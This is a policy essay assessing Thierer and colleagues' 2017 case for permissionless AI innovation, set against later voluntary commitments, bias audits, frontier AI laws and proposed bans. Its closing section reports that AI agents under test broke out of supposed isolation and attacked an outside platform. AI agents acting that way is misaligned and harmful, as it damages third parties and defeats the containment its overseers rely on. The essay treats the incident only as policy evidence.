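Thierer and colleagues put more hope in soft law, meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and agreed practices that are not legally binding. Experts from companies, universities, charities and government meet to identify threats and negotiate a response. Federal agencies had already used this process for facial recognition, online advertising and internet-connected devices.

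The paper's most concrete example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are the national standards bodies of 163 countries. Its technical committees bring together specialists from industry, consumer groups, universities and governments to agree on the text of each standard. In 2014, ISO published safety requirements for personal care robots, covering design, protective measures and information for users. By early 2017, it had published or was preparing about two dozen robotics standards.

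The paper borrows a proposal from the legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach for "governance coordinating committees" to keep track of the many groups at work. Such a committee would follow a technology as it developed, bring the interested parties together and recommend solutions. It would have no power to issue rules, and it would work with existing agencies instead of duplicating their work.

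Soft law can have legal consequences. In a negligence case, a plaintiff may point to an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and doesn't, the FTC may treat the promise as deceptive. Both depend on the standard or code being specific enough for someone to tell whether a company broke it.

Thierer and colleagues also warn that an agency could use threats to get "voluntary" concessions that no statute entitles it to demand, creating "a kind of soft tyranny". The strongest companies might also come to dominate an informal body. Industry can also capture ordinary regulators, but the authors concede that an informal body may be less transparent and its capture harder to reverse. This concession is serious because a company can challenge a formal rule in court, but a judge has little to review when a company gives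 in to a private threat.

Federal policy soon moved in the paper's direction. In November 2020 the White House budget office told agencies in a memorandum on regulating AI to consider alternatives to regulation, such as pilot programmes and voluntary standards, and warned against precautionary rules that set an impossibly high standard. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that mostly writes standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The framework is voluntary, but Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed the framework.

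Seven large AI developers also agreed to a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. Voluntary action produced these policies quickly, at a time when no American statute required them.

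Companies have kept these promises unevenly. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17 percent. A low score may mean that a company didn't disclose its security measures, not that it had none. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so these promises give them little assurance.

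Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities with a more conditional one. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while its competitors continued. That may well be true, but it is also the standard argument for a rule that binds every company. Voluntary commitments are weakest when a company would lose ground to rivals by keeping them.

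### Compensation for lost jobs

On jobs, the paper's argument is mostly historical. Printing put scribes out of work and created an economy of newspapers and libraries. Most Americans once worked on farms. Fewer than 3 percent do now, and the rest found other work. In a 2015 list of the 25 best-paid jobs in demand, Thierer and colleagues count eleven in information technology that government forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s had not mentioned. They also cite a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Thierer and colleagues think it very unlikely that so many people would be permanently out of work.

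The history is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, but some of the newer evidence is weaker. The authors cite a finding that companies making heavy use of industrial robots, including Amazon and Tesla, added 1.25 million jobs in six years. Those companies were growing fast anyway, and some of their new jobs may have replaced jobs at competitors without robots. Counting jobs only at the companies that bought robots can't show what happened to total employment.

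The paper is more careful about the transition. It cites the economist James Bessen's warning that ordinary workers may wait decades to share in the benefits of a major technology. It also reports that workers without a college degree earned about 66 percent as much as graduates until the 1980s, and just over 50 percent by the late 2000s. Automation still passes what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, in the authors' view: the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation, though. Thierer and colleagues say the losers should get it, and they discuss three ways of providing it:

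- **Adjustment assistance** would extend a 1962 programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The authors admit that the programme has serious flaws, and one evaluation they cite found that it did more harm than good on balance. Congress let its authority to take on new workers lapse in 2022.
- **A universal basic income** would pay every citizen a regular sum. The authors trace the idea to Milton Friedman's negative income tax and note that supporters disagree about whether it should replace existing welfare and how to fund it.
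- **A larger Earned Income Tax Credit** would top up low wages. The credit cost $67 billion in 2015 and, by the figures the authors use, had lifted 9.4 million people out of poverty. Because only people with earnings can claim it, it preserves the incentive to work but does nothing for someone who has no job.

The paper doesn't choose among these policies and suggests a combination may work best. It expects the greatest risk to fall on repetitive, low-skilled jobs, which tend to pay less and require less education.

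In a 2026 report, which Axios covered that November in *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

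The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Thierer joined after leaving Mercatus, finds no clear effect of AI on employment in the evidence so far. That is a reasonable reading of the totals. Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom could account for some of the missing office jobs, and a pre-pandemic trend is only a guess at what would have happened without AI. But the lack of a clear effect doesn't show that AI has had none, especially when the change takes the form of jobs that employers never advertise.

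If AI turns out to be responsible, two of the paper's three remedies would miss many of the people affected. Adjustment assistance goes to workers who have lost a job, so a graduate who never got one would not qualify. The tax credit would not help her while she had no earnings, and even with a low-paid job, she generally couldn't claim it before age 25 unless she had a child. A basic income would reach her, but it is by far the most expensive of the three.

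### Algorithmic bias in public and private decisions

All of these remedies have difficulty addressing bias, because the person it harms may never find out. Thierer and colleagues take the evidence of bias seriously, citing Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for typically African-American names brought up advertisements hinting at a criminal record, and criticism of software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. They still oppose mandatory audits of private systems, such as those Pasquale and Citron proposed, because they think audits conducted in secret would create a new opaque authority.

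"Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" predicts that companies will correct most errors themselves, since inaccurate results lose customers and engineers don't want a reputation for racism. It adds that the alternative to an algorithm is usually a person, who may be more prejudiced and harder to examine. It quotes the law professor Anupam Chander: "The ultimate black box is the human mind." This is a good reply to anyone who compares software with a perfectly fair judge. It is also a reason to test the software, because only a test can show whether it is fairer than the person it replaces.

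The paper makes an exception for predictive policing and sentencing software because of "the relationship between these programs and the state", not because of the nature of the programs. The difference is real because a court can imprison a defendant, who has a constitutional right to due process and can't take his case to a competing court the way a dissatisfied shopper can switch search engines.

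A job applicant is somewhere between the two. She doesn't choose the screening software, and if many employers buy it from the same vendor, she may face it wherever she applies. Competition protects her only weakly, because the vendor's customer is the employer, who seldom learns that a rejected applicant would have done well. Similarly, a lender sees which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Employers and lenders therefore get little of the market feedback that corrects bad search results.

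American law does not limit this kind of scrutiny to government, either. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers private employers, and the Supreme Court held in 1971 that it can forbid a hiring test that disproportionately excludes a protected group without a business need, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Federal law also bans discrimination by private lenders and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. The authors are right that existing law may already cover many of these concerns, but that law is hard to reconcile with limiting scrutiny to government use.

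Enforcing it is harder because an applicant who suspects bias needs to know how the software treated everyone else, and the employer or the vendor has those figures. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him more than a hundred times, sued the company in 2023. Two years later a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. Private plaintiffs can still bring these cases if they can get enough information to file.

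An audit could supply the missing figures without anyone reading the code. Suppose a program passes 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The figures don't show why the gap exists or whether the employer can justify it, but an applicant and a court could use them to decide what to investigate. The paper's objection that nobody can learn much from the code of a machine-learning program doesn't apply to this test, and publishing the results would answer much of the complaint about secrecy.

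Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their software is covered, so the missing audits don't prove that the other 373 broke the law. Thierer and his co-authors could fairly cite the result as a warning that a mandate may achieve little. But the fault lies mainly in a loose definition and weak enforcement, and the city could fix both without requiring prior approval to sell hiring software.

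## Frontier AI and the exception for catastrophic harm

Thierer and colleagues wrote about narrow software and expected most AI used in "the next few decades" to remain weak and specialised, like the Siri of 2017, which could not choose between buying gold and buying shares. They called artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can become proficient in many fields with some independence, "by no means inevitable".

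By late 2026 a single frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) could write software, answer medical questions and do original mathematics. "Weak" no longer describes these models, although they still do some office work worse than skilled staff.

The forecast matters to the argument because, if each system does one job, its failures mostly stay within that job, and a government can follow the paper's advice to fit the rules to each application. But nobody can list the applications of a general model in advance, and a model that helps one biologist design a vaccine may help another build a weapon. The paper addresses dangers on that scale in one sentence of footnote 212.

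### The five conditions

Thierer and colleagues accept in their main text that some AI technologies may need more regulation "if they generate substantial risks to public welfare". A footnote adds that this may be the case when the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Thierer and colleagues could mean this as one example among others, or as a test in which a danger must meet all five conditions. The post cited in the footnote, Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), supports the stricter reading. In it, Thierer reprinted a table from his book that sets each condition beside its opposite. According to the table, precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are highly improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial.

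The strict test can exclude a danger with far more expected deaths than one it admits. For example, if one danger has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, another has a 95 percent chance of killing a thousand, and both meet the other four conditions, the exception covers only the second. Yet the first has more than ten times the expected deaths (10,000 versus 950). Requiring the same high probability for every danger is also incompatible with the B/(B + H) threshold, which falls as the possible damage rises.

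Thierer's own examples fit the test badly. He mentions uranium, which governments do not let people own freely. Any particular buyer is very unlikely to build a bomb, so the restriction makes sense only because the damage would be enormous.

Other writers would limit precaution to a narrow set of cases without requiring that the harm be highly probable. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and his co-authors would invoke it only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a widely held view that precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" that nobody can quantify. Policymakers may then use a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

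The probability condition has a purpose, because without some minimum, anyone who can imagine human extinction can justify almost any control. Even a made-up one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure whether the risk from a frontier model is 1 percent or a thousandth of that. Thierer also quotes Sunstein's warning that steps against one catastrophe may create catastrophic risks of their own. These are good reasons to ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, with some evidence for it, and to count the dangers of the remedy, but they are not reasons to require that the disaster be likely.

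It is also strange to require that the danger be immediate, because a government needs time to hire experts and write rules. Thierer's post discusses David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, which is that people can't predict a technology's social effects while it is new, and by the time the effects appear, the technology is hard to control. Waiting for immediate danger makes this dilemma worse.

The paper's preferred remedy fails when harm is irreversible. Damages cannot revive the dead, recall a virus or retrieve a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them. Trial and error also works only if people survive their errors and are still able to learn from them. Thierer's R Street study *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on this point: "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error".

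Thierer's wording of the exception has changed over time. The 2016 book is itself inconsistent, with one sentence omitting probability and another referring to "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes". In a 2020 post on the Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that soft law "simply will not cut it" for some true existential threats, which would still require binding law. He later reserved the most extreme controls, in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The 2023 study repeats this list, including the "or".

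Taken literally, "or" means that any one condition is enough. The 1 percent chance of a million deaths then qualifies, but so do ordinary cars, which threaten life and limb every day, and Thierer doesn't want extreme controls on cars. His examples are a better guide to what he means. In 2022 he wrote that autonomous weapons already met the test and that some police profiling software might. A year later he called the risks of such weapons "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", leaving out both probability and immediacy. In practice he seems to care most about how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it, which is a better test than the one in footnote 212.

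The two lists also applied to different measures. In 2016, meeting the strict list could justify "at least a light version" of precaution. In 2022, the looser list was the test for the most extreme controls, although one would expect the heaviest measures to need the strictest test.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for rules in advance took shape in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, in *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, identified three problems:

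- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them until after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Abilities spread quickly, because others can steal, copy or reproduce a model.

Each of these makes a step in the after-the-fact approach harder, because that approach needs someone to notice the harm, stop it and withdraw the product. Anderljung and his co-authors proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report on the largest models, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Much of their argument was a forecast in 2023, and they admitted that nobody yet knew what the right standards were.

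The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of 30 countries, calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave them no time to respond. Because both risks are real, the dilemma alone doesn't favour acting early or waiting. Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance on what evidence will trigger which precaution, so that they don't act on a guess and have a plan ready when the evidence appears.

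Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell went further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect real risks. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more proof to delay regulation, though this doesn't show that AI is as harmful as tobacco. Their better argument is that AI companies decide much of what outsiders can study, so the first rules should produce evidence, for example through registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

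Thierer's rule puts the burden of proof on critics, which is a problem when the developer holds the test results they need, as in the melanoma example. Requiring developers to publish those results would make the burden fairer without shifting it to them, so a supporter of permissionless innovation could accept the requirement.

### Disclosure, licences and bans

California tried the stricter approach first, in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves and would not have needed a licence, but the state could have sued them after release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed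 the bill, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so nobody has to show that the harm is highly probable.

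The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All must document their models, with some exemptions for open ones, and those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A company doesn't need approval before release, but the European Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

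CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares these laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws may therefore change little at a careful company, but they make it harder for a company to drop a safety promise when a competitor catches up. They also depend on what developers report. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls the laws in California, New York and Illinois progress but also argues for independent checks.

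A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would add those checks. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would have to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, report accidents to a federal centre and accept audits by organisations the centre licenses. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought that blocking so many state laws made it harmful on balance.

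A disclosure law lets a developer release a model after publishing the required documents, even if an official dislikes their contents. A licensing law requires the official's consent, so the developer has to wait and may get no answer. Under a ban, the developer cannot get permission at all. Only licences and bans conflict directly with the 2017 paper's rule against prior restraint, though a disclosure law could move toward licensing if officials gained the power to reject a safety report.

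The United States imposed something close to a licensing requirement on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to turn the models off for every customer to comply. Both models became available again on 1 July.

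In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

### Thierer's answers

In a 2023 study, Thierer asks whether global controls on AI could work and whether they might create greater dangers than they prevent. He thinks pauses are largely futile because major powers won't give up abilities that their adversaries are building. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. Computer code is harder to track than uranium, so enforcing a worldwide limit might require mass surveillance of researchers, and he considers a government with that power dangerous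 in itself.

These are serious objections to a world regulator, but the record on treaties is more mixed than the Soviet example suggests. The study reports that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though it notes that nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to agreements. Hardly any of these objections apply to a national law that makes a few large companies publish their safety plans.

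Thierer faced two supporters of such rules that September in the Brookings webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who had worked on the Anderljung paper, proposed starting with a national register. Developers of the largest models would have to register them and disclose their size, training data, known abilities and test results before anyone could sell or use the models' services. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition pushes even responsible companies to cut corners, so they need shared rules because a company that adopted such rules alone would fall behind its competitors.

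Thierer replied that AI policy was turning into "an all-out war on computation". He preferred to regulate outcomes through the agencies that already oversee drugs, cars and aircraft. He argued that controls on computing power would fail abroad, and said that China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers. Hendrycks answered that these rankings mostly reflected ordinary processors, while frontier AI runs on specialised chips whose supply the United States can influence. That weakens Thierer's example but not his complaint that nobody had found a sensible threshold, since any limit based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

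Thierer and Hadfield agreed on more than their language suggests. Thierer was "all right with certain types of registration" and wouldn't argue against transparency as long as it protected trade secrets and security. Hadfield did not want to start with licences, but she called registration the "seed crystal" of a future agency and expected licensing to follow, which is what Thierer fears. Even without licensing, a regulator who can remove a model from the register can stop its sale.

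By 2025 Thierer was asking Congress for new legislation, mainly to restrain regulators. In April he proposed a moratorium on AI rules in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). The House passed a ten-year limit on state AI laws in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That September Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress should "act promptly to formulate a clear national policy framework". A learning period is reasonable if someone is collecting the evidence. Unless companies are required to disclose information, lawmakers could reach the end of the period knowing little more than what companies had chosen to tell them.

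Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, responded to the June 2026 order with *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*. They had already opposed formal licensing of frontier models, which a White House adviser had suggested. They considered the order worse because officials had acted on "non-public, unexplained concerns", whereas a licensing agency at least has standards that a company can read. They asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

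Much of the new framework extends the 2017 position, which already opposed government by informal threat and allowed limited legislation for hard problems. The framework also fills a gap in footnote 212, which names no one to decide whether a danger meets the conditions and gives a company no way to challenge the decision. The Commerce Department restricted two models without publicly showing that they met any of the conditions.

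But the essay departs from the paper on timing. "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy" recommended letting courts, insurers and voluntary codes address problems before Congress wrote new law. In 2026 Thierer and Chilson wanted a safety statute for a whole class of models, without first requiring proof that those models would cause a catastrophe. Their reason was partly defensive, since a statute would bind the government as well as the companies. The essay doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails the "clear standards", so it is unclear how far its position is from the paper's. If the developer only has to publish the failure, the default is still permissionless. If an official can block the release, the framework includes the prior approval that the 2017 paper opposed.

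Thierer's opposition to bans has not softened. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, attacks the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years and its open-ended pause. The criticism of the pause is fair, because a developer could not know what would end it. Thierer and Thielman also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI profits, since a pause would shrink those profits. This argument is weaker, because a senator can want the public to share in an industry's profits while thinking that part of the industry should stop, much as governments tax alcohol and restrict its sale.

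### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack in August. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

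Supporters of rules in advance can point out that the agents harmed an outside company even though they were supposed to be isolated. A similar attack on a hospital or a power grid might do damage that no court could repair. Thierer's side can answer that the attack was not a catastrophe, that outsiders learned about it within weeks and that a state was in court four months later. Developers can now build better barriers, as the theory of trial and error predicts.

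The incident also counts against licensing models at release, because the harm occurred during testing, before an official reviewing finished products would have seen the model. A rule that could have prevented the attack would have to cover how companies test their models. That would involve regulators in companies' internal research more than most of the laws passed so far do, and much more than Thierer and colleagues wanted in 2017.
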